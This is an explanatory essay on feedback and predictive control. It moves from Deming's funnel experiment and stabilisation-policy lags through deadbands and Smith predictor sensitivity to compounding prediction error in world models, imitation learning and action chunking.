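The statistician and management consultant W. Edwards Deming taught a version of the same problem in which nobody has to estimate what would have happened without action. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel and tries to get it to stop as close as possible to a target marked on a sheet of paper. The marble rolls a little after landing, so it misses even when the funnel is exactly over the target. Quality America reproduces Deming's four rules for what to do between drops.

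Let z(k) be the miss at drop k, measured along one axis, and let e(k) be the random roll on that drop, which has variance σ² and is independent of earlier rolls.

Under rule 1 the funnel stays over the target. Each miss is just the roll, z(k) = e(k), and its variance is σ².

Under rule 2 the experimenter moves the funnel from its present position by −z(k), so a marble that stops 3 centimetres to the right prompts a move of 3 centimetres to the left. Part of z(k) came from the funnel's position and part from the roll. The move cancels the first part exactly and leaves the funnel at −e(k). The next miss is

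z(k+1) = e(k+1) − e(k)

with variance 2σ². The experimenter has doubled the variance by correcting every error.

Rule 2 would be correct if the next roll had the same error as the last one. The experimenter is using the last error to forecast the next, probably without thinking of it as a forecast. In Friedman's terms, the action has the same variance as the disturbance and is uncorrelated with it, so the total variance is σ² + σ² + 0 = 2σ². Correcting only a fraction g of each miss does less harm, with a variance of 2σ²/(2 − g), but any fraction above zero is still worse than leaving the funnel alone.

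Under rule 3 the experimenter also moves the funnel to the opposite side, but measures the distance from the target instead of from the funnel's last position. The funnel goes to −z(k), and

z(k+1) = −z(k) + e(k+1)

The marble swings from side to side, and the variance of its position at drop k is kσ², which grows without limit. This experimenter forgets that the previous move caused part of the miss, much as the first bather forgot the turns of the tap that had not yet affected the water.

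Rule 4 places the funnel over the spot where the marble last stopped, so that

z(k+1) = z(k) + e(k+1)

The variance is again kσ², but the marble drifts away instead of swinging back and forth. A carpenter follows this rule when cutting each board to the length of the last one instead of the original pattern.

A worked example from the University of Alberta applies the four rules to the same fifteen random rolls. These are the misses in the last eight drops:

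| Drop | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | −14 | 6 |
| 9 | −2 | −4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | −11 | 5 |
| 11 | −1 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 6 |
| 13 | −2 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| 15 | −4 | −6 | 0 | 2 |

The average squared miss is about 5 under rule 1, 13 under rule 2, 85 under rule 3 and 23 under rule 4. Rule 3 happens to land on the target at the last drop, after missing by 16 at drop 7. Large misses become more likely as the variance grows, but a single run can still look as if it is improving.

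SPC for Excel describes a similar case in manufacturing, where operators changed a dryer's temperature in response to hourly moisture readings, which made the moisture more variable. Under rule 2, each roll appears in two successive misses with opposite signs, so neighbouring misses have a correlation of −0.5. If the records of a heavily adjusted process keep alternating between too high and too low, somebody may be correcting noise.

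### What if the disturbances persist?

The result of the funnel experiment follows from its assumption that no roll contains any information about the next. Macgregor (1990) objected in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that such situations "do not often occur in the continuous process industries", where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. If a batch of raw material is slightly too wet, the next hour's product will probably be too wet as well.

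One can test the objection by giving the rolls a memory. Suppose that each disturbance is φ times the previous one plus a fresh random part, and that its overall variance is still σ². The correlation between neighbouring disturbances is then φ. Under rule 2 the next miss is the difference between two neighbouring disturbances, with variance 2σ²(1 − φ). An experimenter who knows φ can do better by setting the funnel at −φ times the last disturbance, which leaves σ²(1 − φ²). With σ² = 1:

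| φ | Leave alone | Correct in full (rule 2) | Correct by the best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rows for 0.4 and 0.8 repeat Friedman's figures because this is the same calculation, with the last disturbance as the forecast. Deming is right that full correction is worse than inaction when φ is below 0.5, and when φ is zero the same is true of any correction that opposes the last error. Macgregor is right that full correction is better when φ is above 0.5, and for any positive φ some smaller correction beats inaction. If φ reaches 1, disturbances accumulate, and the variance grows without limit if the funnel is left alone. The dispute is therefore about how often each kind of process occurs, and an engineer can usually settle it for a particular process by recording the disturbances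 and calculating φ.

Economists had the same argument two decades earlier. *Stabilization Policy and Lags* (Cooper and Fischer, 1972) models an economy in which a fraction β of each deviation carries over to the next period and new shocks have a variance of 1. Under a fixed policy, the deviations have a variance of 1/(1 − β²), or about 2.8 when β is 0.8. The best active policy reduces this to 1. The fixed policy is best only when β is zero. For any positive β, weak corrections against recent deviations will always help, even if their effects come with long and variable lags.

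Cooper and Fischer also found that policy should respond more gently when lags are more variable, but more strongly when they are longer. The second result differs from the shower example because policy in their model starts to work in the period in which the government acts, and the rest of its effects arrive gradually. The government can act strongly to get enough immediate effect, then offset the later effects as they arrive. A bather with two steps of dead time gets no immediate effect, however far they turn the tap. The results are therefore evidence against a general rule of inaction, but they don't justify strong reactions when the first effect of an action is delayed.

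Forder and Monnery (2019), in *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, regard the formal analysis as Friedman's most important contribution on stabilisation policy and note that economists have given it relatively little attention since 1976. They blame this partly on Friedman, who relied more on empirical claims about lags when he argued for fixed rules. The formal analysis is the more durable part of his case because it applies whatever causes the poor correlation and doesn't imply that the right amount of action is zero.

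### Deadbands

The calculations so far count only the variation in the controlled quantity, but acting itself often takes time or other resources. Okun mentions the time Congress needs to pass a tax change, which depends little on the size of the change. A small correction may not be worth that effort. This argument hardly applies to a central bank, which can easily take many small steps.

The usual remedy for a fixed cost per action is a deadband, a range around the target within which the agent does nothing. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, trace the theory to George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who in 1963 compared chemical processes, where being off target is the main expense, with machine tools, where each adjustment is expensive. Box and Jenkins assumed a drifting disturbance measured with noise. The best forecast for such a disturbance is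 a running average that moves a fraction λ of the way towards each new reading. The agent acts only when the predicted deviation leaves the band, and then corrects the full predicted deviation.

A rough calculation shows how wide the band should be. Inside it, the predicted deviation wanders in random steps with a standard deviation s. If the band extends a distance b on either side of the target, and b is much larger than s, the prediction takes about b²/s² steps to reach an edge, and its average square on the way is about b²/6. Let each adjustment cost C and each unit of squared deviation cost q per step. The total cost per step that depends on the band is then

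q·b²/6 + C·s²/b²

and it is lowest when b⁴ = 6Cs²/q. Because of the fourth power, an adjustment that costs sixteen times as much justifies a band only twice as wide.

Suppose the one-step forecast errors have variance 1 and λ is 0.1, so that s is 0.1. A band of 1 on either side cuts the number of adjustments from one per step to about one per hundred steps, and raises the average squared deviation only from 1 to about 1.17. This width is best if one adjustment is as bad as about 17 steps one unit off target.

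Using a band, and so leaving small predicted deviations uncorrected, can be better even when adjustments cost nothing. Del Castillo and Göb cite a 1993 result that a similar policy is best when the adjustments themselves are imprecise. If a machine is predicted to be 1 unit off and resetting it introduces an error with a standard deviation of 2, the reset replaces an expected squared deviation of 1 with one of 4. The best band also widens towards the end of a production run, when little time remains for the benefit of a correction to exceed its cost.

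Kramer (1990), in *Process Control From An Economic Point of View*, studied costs that rise with the square of the adjustment, and notes that when actions take effect late, the policy with the least variance can require excessive adjustment. A deadband is the wrong remedy for that kind of cost, because it postpones the correction and then makes it all at once, which costs more than making several smaller adjustments.

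The band should also apply to a forecast based on many readings, not to the latest reading alone. Suppose someone uses rule 2 on the funnel but moves it only after a miss of more than 3σ. With the funnel over the target and normally distributed rolls, such a miss happens about once in 370 drops. Each of these moves is a mistake that puts the funnel more than 3σ off target, where it stays until another large miss prompts a correction. One extreme reading barely changes a running average.

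All deadbands leave some real deviations uncorrected. *Fixes for Deadly Deadband*, in the trade publication Control Global, reports that engineers often set the band too wide in variable-speed motor drives because they don't understand the harm it does, and recommends making it just wider than the noise. That is sensible when changing the setting costs almost nothing, but when adjustments are expensive, the width should depend on both the cost of adjusting and the cost of being off target, as in Box and Jenkins's policy.

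The loss is greatest in systems where deviations grow on their own. If they grow by a factor of 1.2 each step and a correction takes five steps to work, a deviation that has just reached the edge of a band of 1 will grow to about 2.5 before the first correction takes effect. If the agent applies the band to its five-step forecast instead, it will act when the present deviation is about 0.4. But the forecast also multiplies any error in the present reading by about 2.5, so acting earlier causes more false alarms.

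## Why can a slightly wrong model make a predictive controller unstable?

A wrong forecast of an outside disturbance adds error to a stable linear system, but it cannot make deviations grow on their own. In the scalar system, the growth factor under control is a − k regardless of the forecast.

Faanes and Skogestad (2003), in *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, make the same point for linear systems in general and show that such a forecast does more harm than good once the relative error in the model exceeds 100%. Two moderate errors can together reach this limit. If the agent's actions are a third stronger than its model assumes and the disturbance is a third weaker, the correction is twice as large as the disturbance and leaves a deviation as large as the original in the opposite direction. Timing errors matter most for fast disturbances. A correction stops helping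 when it is a sixth of a cycle late, as in Friedman's example of the five-year cycle, and doubles the deviation when it is half a cycle late.

All this assumes that the forecast does not depend on the agent's own actions. That is true of a forecast of a cold evening, but not of the second bather's forecast of the water in the pipe, which is based on the turns the bather has already made. If that forecast is wrong, the next turn will be wrong too, and because the following forecast is based partly on that turn, the error can grow.

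### How the Smith predictor works

The engineer O. J. M. Smith published the standard design for this kind of forecast in 1957. The controller runs a model alongside the real process and feeds it the same actions. It then uses three signals:

- The delay-free prediction, y₀, is what the output would be now if actions took effect at once.
- The delayed prediction, yₙ, is the same signal held back by the assumed delay. It is what the sensor should be reading now.
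- The correction, y − yₙ, is the gap between the actual reading y and the delayed prediction. It contains everything the model has missed.

The controller applies ordinary feedback to the sum y₀ + (y − yₙ). In the shower, y₀ − yₙ is the temperature change from tap turns that the bather has not felt yet. The bather therefore acts on the temperature they feel plus this change.

If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the process, y equals yₙ and the correction is zero. The controller then acts only on y₀, which has no delay. For the shower with a delay of two steps, any gain below 2 is then stable, whereas the limit for ordinary feedback was 0.62.

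The textbook chapter *Predictive Control* simulates a process with a time constant of 1 and a delay of either 1 or 8. With the predictor, the output follows a change of target along the same curve in both cases, but starts later when the delay is longer. Even with the predictor, disturbances go uncorrected for one full delay.

### What one step of error does to the shower

Suppose the bather uses a Smith predictor with an assumed delay of two steps and a gain of 1, and the water starts 10 degrees too cold. If the actual delay is also two steps, a single 10-degree adjustment corrects the temperature.

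If the delay is three steps, the water leaving the tap is still right after that first turn. But at step 3, when the bather expects to feel the change, the water on the skin is still 10 degrees too cold. This feels the same as if someone had opened the kitchen tap, so the bather adds another 10 degrees. That mistaken correction later leads to another unexpected temperature, which prompts another mistaken correction. By step 14 the water leaving the tap is 30 degrees too cold, and by step 18 it is 60 degrees too hot.

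A delay shorter than expected is no safer. If the delay is only one step, the warm water arrives at step 2, before the bather expects it. The bather concludes that something else has warmed the water and turns the heat down by 10 degrees. By step 13 the water leaving the tap is 50 degrees too cold.

Solving the equations for other gains gives the highest gain at which deviations still die out:

| True delay (steps) | Ordinary feedback | Smith predictor set for a delay of 2 |
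|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

When the delay is longer than expected, the predictor still allows a higher gain than ordinary feedback, but a much lower one than it was designed to allow. When the delay is shorter than expected, the predictor is more fragile than ordinary feedback, which always benefits from a shorter delay.

An error in the strength of the tap does less damage. If the gain is 1, the delay is right and the tap is 50% stronger than the bather believes, an overshoot of 5 degrees shrinks to a deviation of 2.5 after the next correction and 1.25 after the one following. The deviations die out as long as the tap is less than twice as strong as expected.

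### Why high gain makes the mismatch worse

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives the general rule behind these numbers. Any difference between the real and modelled responses to an action enters the correction signal. The controller reacts with another action, which produces another difference. If each pass around this loop shrinks oscillations of every frequency, the mismatch dies out and the system is stable, provided that the process and its model are each stable on their own.

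When only the delay is wrong, M is the product of two quantities. One is how strongly the loop would follow an oscillating target if there were no delay. This is close to 1 for slow oscillations and usually falls for fast ones. The other is the difference between two copies of the oscillation shifted by the delay error Δ, which is

2·|sin(ωΔ/2)|

where ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time. For slow oscillations the copies nearly coincide, so the difference is small. When the shift is half a cycle, one copy peaks as the other bottoms out, and the difference is 2. A low gain makes the loop too sluggish to respond to the fast oscillations for which the copies disagree. A high gain makes it respond to them, and the disagreement then grows.

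In the shower, the fastest oscillation alternates between hot and cold at every step. Without a delay, the loop would follow it with strength k/(2 − k), and a delay error of one step makes the difference equal to 2. The loop is therefore stable if 2k/(2 − k) is below 1, which means a gain k below two-thirds. This limit holds for any assumed delay and is only slightly stricter than the exact limits of 0.68 and 0.71 in the table.

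An even simpler rule applies in continuous time to a common design, in which the delay-free loop approaches its target exponentially with a time constant T. Wafi's bound then guarantees stability if the error in the delay is smaller than T. The delay estimate can therefore be off by up to about ten seconds if the controller closes most of a gap in ten seconds, but only by about one second if it does so in one second.

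The speed of the controller determines how large a change in the delay, measured in time units, the system can tolerate. *Predictive Control* gives examples that use the same underlying controller with different delays. The system with a delay of 2 becomes unstable when the delay changes by 27%, and the one with a delay of 8 when it changes by 7%. Both changes are about 0.55 time units, which is a smaller percentage of the longer delay.

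### Three safety margins

Engineers usually check the safety of a loop with two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain of the whole loop could rise before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is how many more degrees of a cycle the loop's response could lag before an oscillation sustained itself. Engineers measure it at a frequency where the loop returns an oscillation at its original size.

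Neither directly measures how wrong the delay can be. The delay margin does, because it is the smallest change in the delay that makes the loop unstable. The bather with a gain of 1 and the right delay has a gain margin of 2, which would reassure most engineers, but a delay margin of less than one step.

A predictive controller with a good phase margin can still become unstable when its model of the delay is slightly wrong. A phase margin of 36 degrees is a tenth of a cycle, which is ten seconds for an oscillation that takes 100 seconds but only a tenth of a second for one that takes a second. Ordinary feedback loops with a long delay usually weaken fast oscillations, so the longer time applies. A tightly tuned Smith predictor can also return fast oscillations at full size, and then the shorter time applies. Palmor showed in 1980 that a predictor with very high gain can have good gain and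 phase margins and still have an arbitrarily small delay margin.

### Is the predictor worth the risk?

*Should we forget the Smith Predictor?* (Grimholt and Skogestad, 2018) compares the original Smith predictor with ordinary PI and PID controllers. A PI controller reacts to the present error and to its integral, the error accumulated so far. A PID controller also reacts to the error's rate of change, which is a crude forecast. Grimholt and Skogestad tuned each controller to respond as well as possible to sudden disturbances while meeting the same robustness limit. This limit caps the largest amplification of any oscillation in the loop, so a limit of 1.1 is very cautious and 1.8 is aggressive.

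At a robustness value of 1.69, the improvements over a PI controller were:

| Process | Smith predictor | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Pure delay | 11% | none |
| Time constant equal to the delay | 23% | 27% |
| Time constant 8 times the delay | 17% | 33% |
| Time constant 20 times the delay | −8% | 35% |

The pure delay should have been the predictor's best case, and it was the only one in which PID did not outperform it. Even there, the predictor's improvement over PID was small, and it fell to 2% with very cautious tuning.

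This comparison favours the predictor, because the measure of robustness does not capture errors in the delay. Grimholt and Skogestad therefore examined one tightly tuned predictor, with a robustness value of 1.81, on a process whose expected delay and time constant were both 1. The loop became unstable when the true delay was between 0.34 and 0.55, between 1.48 and 1.85, or above 2.38, but was stable between these ranges. An ordinary PID controller becomes unstable only when the delay is longer than expected.

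The gaps between these ranges follow from the difference between shifted copies. According to the published equation for this loop, oscillations with a period of about 1.2 return slightly stronger than they left. When the delay is right, they do no harm because they return opposed to the original oscillation. A delay error of about 0.6 in either direction shifts them by half a cycle, so they reinforce it. An error of about 1.2 shifts them by a whole cycle, so they oppose it again. An engineer who found the loop stable at a delay of 2.2 would therefore be wrong to assume it was also safe at 1.6.

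Grimholt and Skogestad conclude that engineers can safely use a well-tuned PI or PID controller instead of the Smith predictor. The evidence supports this for disturbances to simple processes like these four. *Predictive Control* similarly reports that a simplified predictor handled disturbances no better than a PI controller of equal robustness, but it describes the main benefit as following changes of target. A predictor may therefore still be useful in a plant that often switches between products and whose delay is constant and well known.

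### Systems that do not settle by themselves

The original Smith predictor has another weakness in systems where deviations persist or grow. Its correction signal contains a disturbance's effect from one delay ago, so the controller can cancel only that much. If the effect grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the delay is two steps, the effect two steps ago is about 69% of the present effect. The remaining 31% grows with the disturbance, however good the model is. In a system where disturbances simply accumulate, a steady disturbance leaves a constant error.

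In a marginally stable system, such as a frictionless pendulum that swings for ever, deviations neither die out nor grow. Hajdu and Insperger (2014), in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties*, studied such a system with a delay of 1 and varied the number in the model that sets how fast it swings. With a perfect model, the controlled system still swung for ever. If the model underestimated the number slightly, the system was stable for a wide range of gains. Even the smallest overestimate reduced the stable range to a tiny region near zero gain.

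A marginally stable system can tolerate a small mismatch in one direction but none in the other. In Hajdu and Insperger (2013), *Time Domain Analysis of the Smith Predictor in Case of Parameter Uncertainties*, the number is inversely proportional to the pendulum's length, so the dangerous error is to assume that the pendulum is slightly shorter than it is. An engineer who doesn't know the sign of the error has to treat any mismatch as dangerous. Errors in this number mattered more for the pendulum than errors in the delay, the reverse of the shower example.

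A little friction makes the problem less severe. With a damping ratio of about 3.5%, the pendulum tolerated small errors in both directions, but its stable range still shrank sharply when the overestimate rose from 10% to 12%.

Hajdu and Insperger found that a badly wrong model could stabilise an upright pendulum, which falls over without control, when a nearly right model couldn't. The wrong model described a hanging pendulum that swung very fast. Its predictions were so small that they had little effect, and the controller acted mostly on the late measurement, as ordinary feedback does.

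### How engineers make prediction safer

Some modified predictors, like the scalar-system method in the first section, start from the latest measurement and use the model only to predict across the delay. They can control unstable systems because the forecast starts from the measured size of a growing disturbance and projects its growth from there. They still need an accurate model, and Hajdu and Insperger note that even tiny inaccuracies in how a computer evaluates the forecast can destabilise some of them.

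Another remedy is to limit the gain for fast oscillations. If the loop weakens every oscillation above a certain frequency, only a delay longer than expected can destabilise it, as with PID. Grimholt and Skogestad warn that the safety margin can be small, since slightly underestimating how strongly the process responds may make the loop amplify fast oscillations again.

MathWorks takes a related approach in its example of the process with a 94-second dead time. It tests the predictor on two variants of the process, with delays of 90 and 100 seconds and slightly different strengths and time constants. Both the predictor and the PI controller are sensitive to these changes. Putting a slower filter on the correction signal makes the predictor's responses more consistent, but slightly slower when the model is right. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because the correction signal mixes model errors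 with real disturbances, so a filter that reduces the controller's response to one also reduces its response to the other.

The most common answer to worries about wrong models is that industry has long experience with model predictive control (MPC). *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces its use in oil refining and chemicals to the 1970s, including a first application at Shell in 1973. A typical controller measures and replans about once a minute. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), MPC has been standard in various industries since the 1980s. In a survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019), about two-thirds of respondents said MPC had a high impact, though PID ranked first.

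This record shows that a controller can use an imperfect model safely for decades, but not that frequent measurement alone makes it safe. If an action takes ten minutes to have an effect, a controller that measures every minute has taken nine more actions by the time it sees the first result, and it must predict the effect of all ten. Qin and Badgwell describe other safeguards. Many controllers penalise large changes of action or approach the target along a deliberately slow path. Both methods make them less sensitive to model errors for the same reason that a lower gain does. Early versions also used a type of model that works only for stable processes, and ordinary PID loops usually ran beneath the predictive controllers. Much of the economic benefit came from letting a plant run closer to its limits without crossing them, which depends little on precise prediction across a delay.

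Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove that a controller of this kind remains stable if the mismatch between the model and the real system is small enough. They assume that the model is exactly right at the target and that its error elsewhere is at most proportional to the distance from the target and the size of the action. For larger mismatches, *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) adds an adaptive feedback controller, because the usual guarantees become unreliable when the model departs from the real system.

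Learned models do not remove the need for such conditions. Bhan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems*, trained a neural network to forecast across the delay and tested it on a simulated robot arm with five links. They proved only practical stability, meaning that deviations shrink to a small region around the target but not necessarily to zero, and only if the network's error stays within a known bound. Wafi instead kept a conventional predictor and trained the controller in a simulation without delay. The trained controller alone worked for delays of up to about 20 seconds. With the predictor, it followed its target at longer delays, even on an unstable process, but the runs shown were of limited length. Wafi points out that neither the training nor the predictor guarantees stability.

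Earlier guarantees for MPC also weakened as the horizon grew, and failed for an infinite one, because their bounds let the model's error accumulate with every predicted step. Moldenhauer and colleagues avoid this in their new proof by using the stability of the controlled system, which makes deviations shrink from step to step and so counteracts the accumulation.

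## How do prediction errors compound over a planning horizon?

The error accumulation that weakened those earlier guarantees can arise whenever an agent looks several steps ahead with a model that predicts one step at a time. The agent predicts the next state, predicts the following state from that prediction, and continues to its horizon, producing a sequence called a rollout. Every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, so errors can grow along the rollout, which is known as compounding error.

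### The standard bound

Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps, when both follow the same actions. Two things feed into the next error. The model makes a fresh error of at most ε, even if it starts from the correct state. It also carries the old error forward, because it starts from the wrong one. Let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the difference between two starting states in one step. Then

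e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

If the first state is correct, e(1) is at most ε, e(2) is at most ε(1 + L), and e(3) is at most ε(1 + L + L²). After K steps,

e(K) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(K−1))

The sum equals (L^K − 1)/(L − 1), or K when L is 1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the same formula with an extra term, L^K·e(0), for an agent whose estimate of the starting state is wrong.

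In the scalar system from the first section, L is the size of the growth factor a in the agent's model. With ε = 0.01, the bound comes to:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The values in the three rows are still close at ten steps, so a short test may not show which row a model belongs to.

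The value of L also determines how much a better model helps. Suppose an agent can tolerate an error of 0.5. With L = 1, halving ε doubles the number of steps it can predict, from 50 to 100. With L = 1.1, the limit is 18 steps, and halving ε raises it only to 25. Each further halving adds about seven steps.

People usually measure the prediction error ε on recorded data, which can make it look too small. A planner also considers actions that are not in the data, and these may lead to states where the model is much less accurate.

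### Why real errors are often smaller

The formula gives an upper bound on the error, which can be far larger than the actual error because it assumes that every step multiplies differences by the maximum factor and that every new error pushes in the worst direction. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, show that a small error in one predicted state reaches a later state multiplied by the model's sensitivity at each step in between. If one step doubles a difference and the next shrinks it to 0.4 of its size, 0.8 of the original difference remains, whereas a bound with L = 2 allows four times the original.

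Song and Cai trained models to predict the states of 50 connected nodes in networks of seven shapes, and estimated the stretch factor for each shape. The factor ranged from about 9 for a chain to 225 for a fully connected network, in which every node is connected to every other. Over 32 steps, even a factor of 9 would allow an error to grow about 10^30 times, but the median measured error hardly grew, and it was lowest in the fully connected network. Some rollouts did diverge, including all three runs on networks with a few highly connected hubs, where the estimated factor was only 24. The estimated factor was therefore a poor predictor of both the typical error and which models would fail.

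One of the systems Feng and colleagues tested was LeWorldModel, a world model (a learned predictor of how actions change a scene). It compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts those numbers rather than the images. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, its mean squared error over the first 15 steps was 5.9 times its error over the first five. On three other tasks, the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.6. If existing errors carried forward unchanged (L = 1) and each step added an identical error, the ratio would be 7.5. If each step instead added an independent random error, it would be about 2.7. Errors on these tasks therefore grew over this range, but not exponentially.

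A network can also avoid feeding predicted states back into itself by learning to predict all the future states in one pass from a starting state and a list of actions. Feng and colleagues trained such a network, and on the block-pushing task it roughly halved the error over 15 steps, from 0.185 to 0.095. Its error still grew with the horizon, because distant states are harder to predict by any method. Removing the feedback does not guarantee an improvement. An earlier one-pass model did worse than LeWorldModel on one of the four tasks, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target.

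An error bound calculated separately for each part of a system can be too low. Song and Cai analyse models that predict both the state of each node and the connections between nodes. Errors in the predicted connections cause errors in the predicted states, and vice versa. Suppose each kind of error alone would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step, but a fifth of each also passes into the other. The combined error can then grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step, which moves the system from the first row of the table to the last.

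### What does a new observation reset?

Observing the true state resets the accumulated error to zero. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, an agent that observes every fifth step never has an error above 0.061 in its estimate of the present state, while the error can reach 11.6 for an agent that predicts 50 steps without observing. This is the main reason MPC replans so often.

A new observation only partly resets the error. An imprecise sensor leaves an initial error, which the model then amplifies. If the reading arrives τ steps late, the agent still has to predict τ steps to estimate the present state. The model is also no more accurate than before, so the next rollout accumulates errors at the same rate. If a plan extends 50 steps ahead, its last predicted state can still be off by 11.6, however recently the agent observed the world. Replanning helps when the first few actions are right even though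 the end of the plan is wrong.

How much an agent loses by acting without new observations depends on the task. Feng and colleagues' one-pass model succeeded in 29% of block-pushing episodes when it carried out plans of 50 actions without observing the results. In a separate test, where it observed and replanned every five actions, it succeeded in 49%. On a task of moving a point between two rooms, it succeeded in 55% of episodes in both tests.

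### When errors grow in the world itself

Observing the state corrects a rollout's errors about the world. But if an agent's mistakes push the world off course, observation shows the agent the deviation without undoing it. This happens in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from recordings of what the expert did in each situation. Each of the learner's actions is a prediction of what the expert would do. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly different state, where the learner has less evidence about what to do next.

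Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitation learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem safe. In their main result, deviations die out both when nobody acts and when the expert acts, but the learner doesn't know how the system works and can't practise. The result covers learners with "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For every such learning method, there is a problem in the family they construct where the policy's error when run is at least proportional to 1.05^H times its error on the expert's data, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a cap that depends on how sharply the policy may respond.

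The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In a numerical example, the state has two parts, p and q, the actions on them are u and v, and a prime marks the next step.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u | p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + v | q′ = 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

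The relevant recordings start with p = 0, and both experts keep it there. While p is 0, both experts choose u = −0.6q and v = 0, and q shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The learner therefore sees the same data from either system and learns nothing about how the expert would respond to a nonzero p.

Suppose the learner copies what it has seen and adds some response of its own, so that u = c·p − 0.6q. In system A, each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + c, so deviations shrink only if c is below −0.4. In system B, each step multiplies p by c − 0.9, so c must be above −0.1, and no value satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, c = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either system, and an error of 0.01 in p exceeds 1 after 33 steps. The full proof adds a first move that the learner can't copy perfectly, so some error in p always arises.

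In system A, a rise in p pushes q down, and the lower q brings p back down, so doing nothing would have been safe. The expert's response to q cancels this feedback, which does no harm because the expert also corrects p directly. A learner that copies only the response to q cancels the feedback without correcting p.

Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed this in simulation on a system of this kind. As training went on, the standard method copied the recorded actions more accurately but controlled the system less well. Random actions did better than any of the trained policies. They caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate.

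If deviations can grow in the absence of control, the factor worsens to 2^H, which is about a thousand after ten steps. This result holds for every method that learns from the recordings alone, including methods that use randomness or remember the past. It requires a system with enough dimensions, but the number required grows only slowly with the length of the task.

These theorems describe the worst problem in a specially built family, so they don't imply that every robot trained by imitation will fail in this way. Simchowitz and colleagues identify conditions that prevent such failures. If the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states, the guaranteed limit on the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. A learner that knew how the system worked could rule out policies that destabilise it. Errors also compound much less when the learner chooses from a fixed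 list, such as possible next words in a text, because it can often choose exactly the right one, which it will almost never do with a steering angle.

### Why acting without looking can help

Many robot learning systems use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent error from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without control, even though it appears to give up the main advantage of feedback.

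For example, suppose the learner assumes system B above but is really controlling system A. If it observes and reacts at every step, it multiplies p by 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 each time. After 20 steps, an error would be about 17 million times its original size.

Now suppose the learner uses its wrong model to compute 20 actions at once. If p is 0.01 and q is zero, the first action is 0.009. The model predicts that this will bring p to zero, so the other 19 actions are zero. Instead, p rises to 0.023 and later to about 0.031. But the learner does not react to that rise, and the system's own stability brings p down to about 0.004 by the twentieth step. The learner then observes again and makes the same mistake from a smaller starting error.

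Feedback normally corrects errors, but here the learner's response has the wrong sign, so responding more often does more damage. Chunking makes the learner respond less often and gives the system time to recover between responses. Each sequence must be long enough for the recovery to outweigh the mistake, which takes at least 15 steps in this example. A sequence of five steps would still triple the error each time.

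Zhang and colleagues show that the required sequence length generally grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability and the policy's sensitivity. If the sequences are long enough, the policy's error in use is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task lasts. Deviations die out even if the learner's model of the system is inaccurate, as long as the learner's own policy would stabilise the modelled system.

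To get this benefit, a learner must carry out several of its predicted actions before looking again. A learner that predicts 20 actions, carries out one and then predicts again is still reacting at every step. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues varied only how many of the trained model's predicted actions the robot carried out before looking again. Carrying out slightly more actions each time greatly raised the success rate.

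The same policy is dangerous in systems where deviations grow on their own, because they keep growing until the agent observes the state again. For these systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the training data instead. They slightly disturb some of the expert's actions during demonstrations and record what the expert intended to do. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations, which was the information missing in the example of the two systems. They also keep some undisturbed recordings, because a learner trained only on disturbed ones can misjudge how the task normally goes.

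Robots that use action chunking can still correct some errors while executing a chunk. The learned policy often outputs only a desired position for the robot's hand, and a fast, ordinary feedback controller moves the hand there. This controller makes the arm a stable system for the learned policy to command. Industrial predictive controllers are similarly layered above PID loops, which keep correcting errors between the predictive controller's observations.

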